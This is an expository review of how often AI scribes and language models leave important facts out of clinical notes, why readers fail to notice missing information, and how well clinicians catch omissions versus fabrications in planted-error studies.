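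The researchers also measured how much the instruction mattered. For about a fifth of the notes, they had the stricter of the two models review the same candidates again, this time keeping anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of candidates it accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. The full panel had found at least one error in 27.8% of these notes, while the stricter model found at least one in 96.5% under the lenient instruction. The headline figure of "one note in three" therefore reflects a strict standard, and a more lenient instruction could have produced a much higher one.

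But the reviewers' strictness doesn't fully explain why the census found such a low share of omissions. On the same candidates, omissions made up 22% to 34% of accepted errors, depending on the model and the instruction. Even if the reviewers had accepted every candidate, the share would have been only 31%, far below the 54% to 86% in the other audits. The rest of the difference must come from the products, the consultations or the search for candidates. Nobody has separated the effects of these three, but reviewers cannot add back omissions that the search missed.

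Counts of individual errors can be too high as well. The 12 passes often found the same problem more than once, and Fox and colleagues did not merge the duplicates. They estimate that the 618 verified errors represent about 265 distinct ones. The duplicates don't affect the share of notes with an error, since each note counts only once.

### Disagreement about what is important

Counts of important omissions also depend on who decides what is important. As mentioned earlier, the models that graded importance for Fox and colleagues reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.177 without a written rubric and 0.662 with one. Kappa measures how far two graders agree beyond what chance alone would produce:

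- kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders sort 100 facts into important and unimportant, and each calls 80 of them important. If they chose those 80 at random, they would still agree on about 68 facts, calling 64 important and 4 unimportant. If they actually agree on 74, kappa is (0.74 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.19, so agreement on roughly three facts in four can be little better than chance. If they agree on 89, kappa is 0.66. These two values are close to the ones Fox and colleagues report.

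Matching totals can also hide low agreement. When the two graders agree on 74 facts, each calls 13 facts important that the other does not. If a note leaves out exactly those 26 facts, each grader will report 13 important omissions, but they will have none in common.

A rubric can make graders more consistent without making their grades more accurate. Both models graded details as more serious with the rubric than models did without it, which would raise the number of critical omissions. In another comparison, models from the same family graded with and without the rubric, and the agreement between their grades was only 0.39 (kappa). The rubric therefore changed many grades, but it improved them only if its criteria suit the people who will read the notes.

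Clinicians' judgments aren't a much more reliable standard. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Bergman and colleagues in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine. Their agreement was 0.24 on Gwet's AC1, another measure that corrects for chance and has a similar scale.

### Errors in the answer key

Researchers often avoid judging importance themselves by comparing the AI's note with one that a clinician wrote for the same consultation. To test this approach, Fox and colleagues checked 98 of these reference notes against their transcripts, 53 from PriMock57, a British collection of mock consultations, and 45 from ACI-Bench, an American one. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in PriMock57 and 7.1 in ACI-Bench.

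Missing facts were the most common problem in the British notes, making up 574 of the 1,030 discrepancies, or about 11 per note. The test was demanding because it judged the notes against the transcript, and a good note can leave out much of what people say. But 345 of the 1,030 discrepancies were graded "critical".

Errors in a reference note can make an omission count too low or too high. Suppose the doctor of the woman with the cough had written his own note and forgotten her penicillin allergy. If a researcher used that note as the answer key, the AI note would not be penalized for leaving out the allergy. A better AI note that included it could score lower on precision, because the key would not support that claim. If the doctor had also added from memory that the woman once had pneumonia, which nobody mentioned on the phone, the researcher would count its absence from the AI note as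 an omission, even though the scribe never heard it.

Because of these problems, Fox and colleagues built OmissionBench, their test set for LLM judges, from facts taken from the transcripts. They then removed chosen facts from repaired notes, so they knew which facts were missing.

### Do people leave out less?

Clinicians also omit a lot from their notes, so an AI omission rate means little without a human rate to compare it with. Asgari and colleagues cite an estimate from Moramarco and colleagues that human-written notes contain on average at least one error and four omissions. The AI notes in Asgari's study averaged 3.8 omitted sentences, which looks similar, but the first figure counts omissions and the second counts sentences.

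They also conclude that their best versions made fewer major errors than people do. The evidence for this is thin because, as they acknowledge, the earlier study did not assess how the human errors affected patient safety. The human baseline also depends on the method. The estimate of four omissions apparently comes from the same British collection in which Fox and colleagues counted about 11 missing facts per note.

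*Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025) compared AI with doctors more directly. Seven family doctors wrote 70 simulated patient records. For each record, GPT-4 and one of the doctors wrote a summary of about 100 words, and three other doctors rated both summaries. The raters considered the AI summaries less likely to omit important information but gave the doctors' summaries a slightly higher overall score, 7.39 out of 10 against 7.00.

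The AI summaries may have omitted less partly because they were less selective. Raters agreed that a summary was free of superfluous information in 92% of their ratings of the doctors' summaries, but in only 41% of their ratings of GPT-4's. Raters weren't told who had written each summary, but they guessed correctly about 90% of the time, so their opinions of AI could have affected the scores.

Not every comparison favors AI. Fox and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Reddy and colleagues in which 30 raters scored notes from 11 AI scribes lower than notes from 18 people on every aspect of quality. Fox and colleagues' own census included no human-written notes, so their 31.3% can't show whether a scribe makes a patient's record better or worse. Answering that would require applying the same strict review to doctors' notes of the same consultations.

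### Where researchers look

Researchers seem to look for omissions much less often than for fabrications, and errors that nobody looks for don't get counted. Reiter's search described earlier found no mention of omissions. He also searched the 2025 papers from EMNLP, another large conference on language technology, and found 64 about hallucination and one about omission. In a collection of the field's papers from early 2024, the ratio was about five to one, so he believes the neglect has become worse.

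A word search is a crude measure, since papers on "coverage", "recall" or "completeness" may study omissions without using the term. Reiter suggests that researchers prefer to study hallucinations partly because they are easier to detect. He also cites a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues of LLM recommendations for 100 real medical cases. By his account, the models gave potentially seriously harmful responses in 23% of the cases, and 76% of those were omissions.

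## Why does a fluent but incomplete text seem complete to its reader?

People have trouble noticing what is missing from a text, a picture or a list, whoever made it. When a machine wrote the text, reviewers may also rely on the machine instead of looking for omissions themselves. A doctor checking a colleague's note faces only the first problem, while one checking an AI scribe's note may face both. Psychologists have measured people's insensitivity to missing information since the 1970s. Experiments on reliance on machines often test wrong advice, which is closer to a fabrication than to an omission.

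### A car that won't start

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system could fail into branches. Engineers use it to judge how likely a failure is. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied whether people notice when such a tree is missing some of its branches. Their tree showed reasons a car might fail to start, with six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". One group of students saw the full tree, and two groups saw trees without three of the six named branches. The students then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

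The number given to "all other problems" shows how much a student thinks the tree leaves out. Students with a shortened tree should therefore have moved the whole share of the missing branches into it. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the average estimates:

| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | Shortened tree A (29 students) | Shortened tree B (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
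| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5 | removed | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | removed | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1 | removed | 7.3 |
| **All other problems** | **7.8** | **14.0** | **22.7** |
| What "all other problems" should have been | | 46.8 | 61.1 |

When students saw tree A, a diagram of why a car might not start with some of the causes removed, the share of failures they assigned to "all other problems" less than doubled, though it should have risen sixfold. They mostly attributed the missing failures to the branches they could see, such as the battery. In a further study, people who saw shortened trees also thought a car was less likely to fail to start than people who saw full trees did.

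The values in the last row come from the group with the full tree, not from garage records, so they show that the groups were inconsistent with each other but not which was closer to the truth.

The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw tree A. The mechanics with tree A gave "all other problems" 21.5, while the answers from those with the full tree implied 44.1. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, although by their figures the mechanics made 41% of the necessary adjustment, compared with 16% for students with the same tree. With groups this small, the difference could be chance, but in a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were also more accurate than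 people who knew less, though they still failed to adjust fully for missing branches.

It is less clear why people adjust so little. Slovic and colleagues discuss the result under the heading of availability, the tendency to judge something as common when examples come easily to mind. A student who doesn't see the word "ignition" may not think of ignition faults. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested this explanation and two others, ambiguity and credibility. Ambiguity could matter because some causes fit more than one branch, so a student might count an electrical fault under the battery when the tree has no branch for ignition.

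The credibility explanation would make the students' judgment seem more reasonable, since they may have assumed that whoever drew the tree had included the main causes. The instructions described the listed branches as "major deficiencies" and warned that these probably didn't cover everything, so a student who took this wording at face value would expect the remaining causes to be minor.

Readers of a summary can reason the same way, since a competent author includes the main points. The woman's next doctor might see no allergy in the note about her cough and conclude that she has none. That inference would be fair if a careful colleague had written the note, but it fails when the author's criteria for what to include differ from the reader's or the author doesn't apply them reliably.

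### Deaths missing from the newspaper

Omissions can also distort people's beliefs even when everything they read is true. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organization, estimated how many people die each year from 41 causes. Combs and Slovic then counted the deaths that two newspapers, one in Oregon and one in Massachusetts, had reported in alternate months over a year.

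| | Diabetes | Homicide |
|---|---|---|
| Actual deaths per year (per 205 million US residents) | 38,950 | 18,860 |
| Participants' estimate | 1,476 | 5,582 |
| Deaths reported in the Oregon newspaper | 0 | 278 |
| Deaths reported in the Massachusetts newspaper | 1 | 208 |

Diabetes killed about twice as many people as homicide, but the participants estimated that homicide killed almost four times as many as diabetes. A reader could have confirmed every murder report without learning that diabetes killed more people.

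Across all 41 causes, the estimates followed the newspapers' coverage closely. The correlation was about 0.70, and it rose to 0.89 for one newspaper and 0.85 for the other when the researchers held the actual death rates constant. They caution that this doesn't prove the newspapers caused the mistakes, because editors may also report what their readers already consider important.

The participants' confidence was a poor guide to what they were missing. In a related experiment, 30% of people gave odds of more than 50 to 1 that homicide is more frequent than suicide, although suicide is more frequent. Slovic and colleagues suggest that murders came to mind more easily and that people didn't consider how unreliable ease of recall is as a sign of frequency.

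### Half of an article

Consumer psychologists call this insensitivity to missing information "omission neglect". Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, tested it with continuous prose, which is closer to a clinical note than a fault tree is. They recruited 1,261 people in the United States through an online platform to read an article about a school whose water supply was drying up. The readers had to recommend either merging the school with another or keeping the two separate.

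The control group's article contained three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral piece of information. The other readers got the neutral information and only one side's three arguments. The researchers didn't tell them that another version existed.

Readers of the one-sided articles rated their information as adequate as the control group rated theirs, with an average difference of 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval −0.021 to 0.022). They also felt just as competent to make the decision. But the missing arguments strongly affected their recommendations. In the control group, 55% favored merging. The share was 33 percentage points higher among people who read only the arguments for merging and 32 points lower among those who read only the arguments against.

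People who read only half the article's arguments were also slightly more confident in their recommendation than the control group, who had read more of the article (71 out of 100 compared with 65). When some of them then read the arguments they had missed, their confidence fell from 71 to 67.

The study supports a narrower conclusion than its title suggests. The adequacy score combines five questions, and only one is about whether there was enough information. The other four are about whether the information was relevant, believable, important and trustworthy, and half an article can be all of these. Readers also didn't think they knew everything. Their average answer on whether they still had questions about important details was near the middle of the scale. Their curiosity about a second article averaged 70 out of 100, but readers can want to know more without suspecting that someone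 removed half the case.

First impressions were easier to undo than the researchers had predicted. Most people kept their original recommendation after reading the other side, but about a third changed it, and as a group they then favored merging about as often as the control group. Readers could use the missing arguments once they had them, but the one-sided article had not made them feel that anything was missing.

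### Added and deleted details

In the fault-tree and school-article studies, the researchers only removed material, so the results don't show whether people notice an omission less easily than an addition. Maki (1989) compared the two directly in *Recognition of added and deleted details in scripts*. She had 32 students read short descriptions of routine activities, such as making a meal at home. Some actions included a detail ("She poured the milk") and others didn't ("She poured the beverages"). The students then saw the actions again, half with a detail added or deleted, and judged whether each was the same as before. They knew to expect both kinds of change.

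Students tested after ten minutes wrongly accepted 39% of the actions with a deleted detail as unchanged, but only 15% of those with an added detail. For students tested after a week, the figures were 66% and 28%.

When the test left out a detail from the original, students missed the omission as often if the detail was unexpected as if it was expected. By contrast, they noticed an added detail more often if it was unexpected, such as champagne in place of milk. If the same is true of clinical notes, readers could overlook a missing fact as easily when it is rare and dangerous as when it is routine.

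Maki also ran an experiment in which the students chose between two versions of each action, one with the detail and one without. They could see the detail and didn't have to recall it, but they still did worse on actions that had originally included it, so forgetting alone doesn't explain why they missed deletions. All of these students were working from memory, whereas a reviewer with the recording of a call can replay it.

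Experiments with animals show a similar asymmetry, which psychologists call the feature-positive effect. Pigeons, for example, learn more easily to expect food when a light or sound appears than when one is removed.

Whether people notice additions or deletions more easily depends on which version they treat as the reference. Maki describes experiments by Agostinelli and colleagues (1986), who showed people line drawings of objects and later tested them with altered drawings, such as a car with its bumper removed. People got better at noticing additions when they had seen the originals more often, but their detection of deletions stayed at chance even after six viewings. When the researchers instead told people what the test would involve, showed them a single drawing and tested them almost immediately, people noticed deletions more often than additions.

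The researchers had predicted this reversal. People normally start from the picture in front of them and compare it with memory, so they notice a feature that is new. With a fresh memory of one drawing, they can start from the original and notice that one of its features is missing. Reviewing a note by starting from the note itself is like the original procedure, while starting from the recording is like the revised one. The results therefore suggest starting from the recording, but because the drawings were simple, they don't show how well this would work for notes.

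### Automation bias and the other meaning of "omission"

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of searching and judging for oneself. Researchers first described it in aviation. In a review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that it affects both experts and novices, in teams and individually, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. They think attention explains much of it. Complacency, a related problem, appears when people's manual tasks compete with an automated one for their attention.

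Studies of automation also use the term "omission error", but for something a person does. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) distinguishes commission errors, in which clinicians follow incorrect AI advice, from omission errors, in which they fail to act because the AI did not prompt them. An omission in a text is a missing fact, whether or not anyone acts on it. The two can occur separately or together:

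- Prescribing software fails to warn of a dangerous combination of drugs, and the doctor prescribes it. This is an omission error, although no generated text lacks a fact.
- An AI scribe leaves out a penicillin allergy, and the doctor adds it before signing. The draft had an omission, but the doctor made no omission error.
- The scribe leaves out the allergy and the doctor signs the note unchanged. The note has an omission, and the doctor has made an omission error.

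A count of "omission errors" from an automation study therefore can't be used as a count of missing facts in generated texts. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues distinguish two kinds of machine failure, associating incorrect advice with automation bias and missing advice with complacency. They study how people react to the first failure after a run of correct performance. When an AI scribe omits an allergy, the failure resembles missing advice, except that the doctor still receives a note that looks finished instead of an empty screen.

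Experiments with incorrect advice have found large effects. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
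|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. However, the researchers made up the suggestions, and these were probably wrong more often than a usable product's would be. The radiologists were also judging images, not text.

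Other studies also show that medical professionals can defer to a machine against their own judgement. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, whose accuracy fell significantly below baseline when the AI's recommendation was wrong. The review of AI use by psychologists mentioned above cites a randomized trial that found significant automation bias among physicians using a current LLM, even when its answers were incorrect. In all of these studies, the AI gave people false information, so they don't measure whether people are less likely to notice that a fact is missing when an AI omits it.

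*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify independently. Without a list of required facts, checking a note for omissions usually takes more work than checking its claims, so reviewers may defer more on completeness than on accuracy. This prediction comes from studies of other tasks. Experiments that plant both omissions and fabrications in the same texts test more directly what reviewers catch.

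Automation bias does not always occur. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) reports a sign of overreliance among doctors who received suggestions during a consultation. But it also describes an earlier randomized study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. Copying the model's answers should have improved the physicians' results, so they apparently gave those answers too little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias.

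### Does polished writing make a text seem complete?

LLMs write fluently even when the content is poor, so their style may persuade readers that nothing is missing. *Augmentation or erosion* considers it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* (2026) reports a warning from viewpoint and survey papers that convenient, fluent output may encourage people to accept it too early. Such papers record clinicians' and educators' concerns, but they can't show how fluency affects readers.

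Trusting a text more does not necessarily make it seem complete. A reader might believe every sentence of a well-written note and still suspect that it was too short. To test whether fluency makes a text seem complete, researchers could take notes with the same omission, rewrite half of them as rough fragments without changing their content, and ask readers whether anything is missing. If readers of the polished versions said "no" more often, fluency would be the likely cause.

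The experiments on absence show that an incomplete text can seem complete without being fluent. A fault tree is only a labeled diagram, yet students accepted shortened versions almost as if they were whole. The school article was equally readable in its full and one-sided versions, so fluency can't explain why both seemed adequate.

Even when readers pay no attention to style, good prose may still hide omissions by removing the clues that a rougher text would contain. A form would show an empty box for allergies, but the AI scribe's note goes straight from the woman's asthma to her job as a librarian, and the sentences connect as well as they would if an allergy were mentioned between them.

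### The draft as an agenda

A draft may also affect which questions a reviewer asks. A doctor who reads the invented note from top to bottom can ask whether each claim is true, and may delete the chest examination when he remembers that he was on the telephone. After the last sentence he may feel that he has finished the review, although he considered only the claims in the scribe's note, and none of them mentioned penicillin.

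If the doctor had written the note himself, he would have had to decide what to write after each sentence, and he might have reached allergies by following his usual routine. With a draft in front of him, he can skip that step. The draft also has no line to remind him that something might be missing. The students' shortened fault trees did have one, labeled "all other problems", and the students still allowed too little for it.

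If drafts set the agenda in this way, texts that clinicians edit should resemble the AI draft more than texts they write unaided do. One trial made a related comparison and found no such effect. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a chatbot called PreA assessed patients before they saw a physician, and the researchers compared these physicians' notes with those of physicians who worked without it. An attempt to classify the notes by group did little better than chance (F1 score 0.57, *P* = 0.81), and the notes did not differ significantly in any of five areas, including history-taking, diagnosis and treatment plans.

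They call this compelling evidence that the physicians did not directly adopt what the LLM wrote. It's reasonable evidence against wholesale copying, but a bulk comparison of notes could easily miss a single fact that a physician would otherwise have asked about. The chatbot also gave its assessment before the consultation, so the physicians still had to question the patient and reach their own conclusions. An AI scribe writes its draft afterwards, when the doctor has no further reason to go over the patient's history.

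### Readers who notice the gap

Readers do notice some omissions in AI drafts. The physicians in the studies by Taylor and colleagues and by Kahl and colleagues reported missing information more often than hallucinations, so a fluent draft does not always seem complete to its reader.

Taylor's physicians had conducted the visits themselves, so they could compare each draft with their own memory of the patient. Similarly, in the revised procedure of the drawing experiments, people started from a fresh memory of the original and noticed what was missing. Readers can also use their knowledge of the subject to judge what a text should include, as the mechanics partly did. They already knew that ignition systems fail and didn't need a reminder from the diagram.

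Even these physicians may have overlooked other omissions, and the next doctor to open the note has less information because she wasn't on the call. She knows that many antibiotics are penicillins, so she can expect a note about an infection to mention allergies. But nothing in her training would lead her to expect a particular fact about this patient, such as a fall the week before.

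## Do human reviewers miss omissions more often than fabrications?

Studies so far don't show that human reviewers miss omissions more often than fabrications. In the experiment that comes closest to testing this, physicians caught roughly a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages, whether the draft contained something wrong or lacked something important. But that experiment was small, and its errors were not typical omissions and fabrications. Other studies measured only one kind of error, or measured both under conditions unlike approving an AI scribe's note.

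Some researchers expect reviewers to miss omissions more often than fabrications. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) bases this expectation on automation bias and the difficulty of noticing that a detail is missing. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor for LLM-based clinical AI* (2026) predicts that omissions will probably go undetected when a tool searches a long patient record, although the researchers know of no large-scale study of the consequences. Both papers base their expectations on how review works, not on measurements of what reviewers catch.

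Measuring that requires a catch rate for each type of error:

- catch rate = errors of that type that reviewers catch ÷ errors of that type in the texts

To tell which type of error reviewers miss more often, we need to know how many of each the text contains, as well as how many they report. Suppose 100 notes contain 400 omissions and 40 fabrications, and reviewers report 80 omissions and 20 fabrications. They have reported four times as many omissions as fabrications, but they caught only 20% of the omissions, compared with 50% of the fabrications. So the physicians in Taylor's study, who reported omissions more often than hallucinations, may still have been worse at finding omissions.

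When errors occur naturally, nobody knows the true total. Fox and colleagues describe a five-country study by Bergman and colleagues in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-generated notes, while an automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of the same notes. The clinicians may have missed errors, the software may have raised false alarms, or both. In a planted-error study, researchers know the total because they put the errors into the texts themselves.

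### Twenty physicians and four flawed messages

Biro and colleagues published such a study in 2025, separate from their test of AI scribes. It concerned patient portal messages, which patients send to their doctors through a secure website. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies, four of which contained a significant error:

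- a typo in the name of a medication
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

The typo and the vaccination guidance are errors in what the drafts included. The other two drafts failed to warn of an emergency, which is closer to an omission.

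Of the 20 physicians, 13 to 15 failed to correct each error adequately, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, so five to seven caught each one. Medical Economics reports that only five flagged the ketoacidosis, and PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed about two thirds of the flawed drafts on average. These figures fit together best if seven physicians caught each of the other three errors. The physicians would then have caught 12 of 40 omissions (30%) and 14 of 40 other errors (35%), since each of the 20 physicians reviewed two drafts of each kind.

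That agrees with Fox and colleagues, who report that reviewers caught a quarter to a third of each type. They conclude that the difficulty with omissions seems specific to machine reviewers. The study is too small to support this. If the 80 decisions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from omissions being caught about 15 percentage points more often to the other errors being caught about 25 points more often. The results do make a very large gap unlikely, such as physicians catching 80% of one type and 20% of the other.

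More physicians would have narrowed the interval, but there would still have been only two drafts of each type. The error in one of them could have been unusually hard to spot for reasons unrelated to the draft's type. A typo, for example, is easy to overlook in any text.

The errors are also poor examples of the two types. The invented note about the cough doesn't mention allergies, so a reviewer has nothing to disagree with. The reply about the sick child offered generic advice about stomach viruses, which a physician could recognize as wrong for that child. The outdated vaccination guidance was presumably once correct, so a physician could spot the error only by knowing that the guidance had changed.

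Similar catch rates are consistent with the argument that a reviewer can look up a fabrication but not an omission, because this difference helps only reviewers who look things up. Between seven and nine physicians sent each flawed draft unchanged, and another four to eight edited it but left the error in place. If the physicians mostly read the drafts and corrected whatever seemed odd, a fabrication would have been easier to catch than an omission only if it looked odd.

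Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use, although all but one had sent at least one message with an error.

### Some visible errors are hard to catch

In a randomized trial in a pediatric emergency department, clinicians caught two kinds of error at very different rates, even though both were present in the text. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes how a language model drafted discharge documents for 58 children, which clinicians then edited and signed.

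| Error in the AI drafts | Number | Corrected by clinicians | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 | 82% |
| Wrongly expanded abbreviation | 22 | 6 | 27% |

The difference is 55 percentage points, much larger than the apparent difference between omissions and other errors in the message study. It is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 22 errors of each kind.

A wrongly expanded abbreviation may be harder to notice because it looks like routine rewriting. In a medical record, "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, and either would read naturally in a patient's history. A clinician who remembers the visit is more likely to notice a treatment that never took place. Some clinicians may also have noticed a wrong expansion but thought it too minor to correct. Reviewers of the trial's 117 final records, including 59 produced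 without the model, rated none of the discrepancies as seriously consequential.

Yesil gives no figure for omissions, so the trial doesn't show whether they are harder to catch than fabrications. It does show that the answer would depend on which fabrications they were compared with. For example, if clinicians had caught half of the omissions, omissions would have been harder to catch than unsupported additions but easier than wrong expansions.

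The clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts (83%), but 16 of the 22 wrong expansions remained. A hospital that counted only edits might conclude that the clinicians were reviewing carefully.

### Does editing add content or remove it?

Reviewers who edit a draft can restore missing facts, but they can also delete facts that belong there. Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, tested this at a hospital in Seoul. Six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases. After an hour's break, they edited AI drafts for the same cases. Three other physicians then rated all the notes from 1 to 5 without being told which was which:

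| Average rating | Physicians' own notes | AI drafts | Edited drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical utility | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

Editing made the drafts more concise but slightly less complete, which suggests the physicians removed more than they added. The loss may not have mattered much, since the raters found the edited drafts as useful as the originals. The edited drafts were also more complete than the notes the physicians wrote themselves.

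The drop in completeness is uncertain. Each rater saw the same AI draft six times, once beside each physician's notes, and could have learned to recognize it. When the researchers used only each rater's first assessment of each case, the edited and unedited drafts no longer differed significantly in completeness. But this analysis had only a sixth as many ratings, so it could easily have missed a small difference.

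Song and colleagues also looked for errors in the 50 drafts and found six omissions and one fabrication, a record of a splint and a dressing that the patient never received. Five of the six physicians removed the fabrication, but the least experienced one left it in.

For the omissions, the researchers checked the notes that the physicians had written themselves. Of these 36 notes (six cases times six physicians), 21 lacked the same fact. The researchers reasonably take this as a sign that the missing facts were not critical to safety, but the other 15 notes included the fact, so the physicians who wrote them had considered it worth recording an hour earlier.

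The paper doesn't report whether reviewers restored the omitted information when they edited the draft, so it gives a catch rate for a single fabrication but none for omissions. Checking would require reading only 15 edited notes and would directly test whether a draft makes people overlook omissions.

The edited notes stayed close to the drafts. On a scale where 1 means identical wording, their similarity was 0.83 to the AI drafts and 0.69 to the physicians' own notes. Edited text keeps much of its original wording, so this is only weak evidence that the drafts determined which facts the physicians included. Physicians took a median of 32 seconds to edit a draft, compared with 69.5 seconds to write a note from scratch. That leaves little time to search a patient's record for missing facts.

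### When reviewers look for omissions

Clinicians do add missing content when asked to look for it. In *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians reviewed AI summaries of consultations and hospital stays. They highlighted important source content that the summaries lacked, then edited the summaries. An automated check found fewer omissions after editing.

In the 38 reviews done without software help, the clinicians highlighted an average of 50.4% of the omissions, even though they spent 11.4 minutes on each review, about 20 times as long as the physicians in Seoul spent editing a note. The two studies used different documents, so this comparison doesn't show how much extra time helps reviewers find omissions.

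In another 37 reviews, software marked source sentences that it judged important and missing from the summary. The clinicians then highlighted 60.3% of the omissions themselves, an increase that could be due to chance (*P* = 0.08). Together, the clinicians and the software identified 79.0%, and the reviews took no longer.

GPT-5 had decided what counted as an omission, using a human-written summary as a guide. To check its decisions, two clinicians independently labeled a small sample of the documents. Their agreement with each other on omissions was 0.85 for hospital summaries and 0.72 for consultation notes, on an overlap score where 1 means identical lists. GPT-5's agreement with them was slightly lower, at 0.80 and 0.66. So some of the omissions that reviewers "missed" were probably facts they saw and considered unnecessary.

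Fox and colleagues call 50.4% an optimistic upper bound on what people catch, because the clinicians had the source in front of them. The clinicians had also been asked to look for missing content, which should have helped. But disagreement about what counts as an omission lowers the figure, so clinicians could do better against a list of omissions they all accepted.

This study doesn't fairly compare omissions with fabrications either, because its instructions directed the clinicians to look for missing content. Reviewers will probably find more errors of a given type when they are told to look for them.

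### Omissions that a reader can see

In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in Chinese hospital reports and gave 100 of the reports to radiologists to proofread. Half of these reports had no errors, and the other half contained 64 errors of five types.

Two radiology residents (doctors in training) caught about half of all errors (51.6% and 53.1%). They caught 25% and 50% of the critical omissions, and each caught 33% of a mixed group that included wrong dates and units. The 64 errors were divided among five types, leaving about a dozen per type, too few to rank the types by difficulty.

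A reader could also find these omissions without consulting a source. A radiology report lists what the scan shows under "Findings" and gives a conclusion under "Impression". In one example, the findings describe swelling and fluid in the sinuses, but the impression calls the study normal. Another kind of omission, a missing "no" that turns "no fracture" into "fracture", would be a fabrication under the definitions used here.

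According to Fox and colleagues' summary of the same study, the 12 radiologists caught between 42% and 92% of omissions, with an average of 61.8%. This range is hard to reconcile with the 25% that Shen and colleagues report for one resident. Whichever figures are correct, the task was easier than noticing that a note lacks an allergy mentioned only in a phone call.

An earlier experiment by Gertz and colleagues also mixed omissions with insertions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right. According to the review *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and less senior radiologists and residents caught 80.0%. These rates combine all the error types, so a high catch rate for spelling mistakes could hide a low one for omissions.

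### Can the rates be compared across studies?

The table shows why a catch rate for omissions from one study can't be compared with a catch rate for fabrications from another.

| Study | Material for checking | Reviewers' task | Omissions caught | Other errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues (messages) | Patient's message | Edit and send replies | About 30% | About 35% |
| Pediatric trial described by Yesil | Own patients' charts | Edit and sign documents | No figure | 82% of additions, 27% of wrong expansions |
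| Song and colleagues | Patient's record | Edit notes | No figure | 5 of 6 physicians removed the one fabrication |
| Bedi and colleagues | Full source | Find missing content and edit | 50.4% | No comparable figure |
| Shen and colleagues (two residents) | Only the report | Find errors | 25% and 50% | 33% of the mixed group |

Some published scores measure accuracy rather than the share of errors caught. Fox and colleagues cite two physicians who scored 0.81 and 0.69 on MEDEC, a collection of clinical texts whose planted errors are all incorrect statements. Both scores are higher than the 50.4% for omissions, but this doesn't show that people are better at finding incorrect statements, because accuracy also gives credit for recognizing that a sound text is sound. In a collection where half the texts are sound, a physician who caught only half the errors and raised no false alarms would score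 0.75.

Reviewers' expectations also differ. Half of the radiology reports in Shen's test contained errors, compared with 4 of the 18 messages in Biro's. Someone who expects errors will probably read more closely than a doctor who has just signed 30 good notes. Healthcare professionals surveyed in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* reported verifying an average of 70% of the documentation that generative AI drafted for them. Those who trusted the AI more verified less, and those who had seen it make errors verified more. Reviewers who are told that a test contains errors may therefore find more of them than they would in their usual work.

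None of these studies compared reviewers who had been present at a consultation with reviewers who had not. A doctor's memory of the patient should help with both types of error, but it is unclear whether it helps more with omissions.

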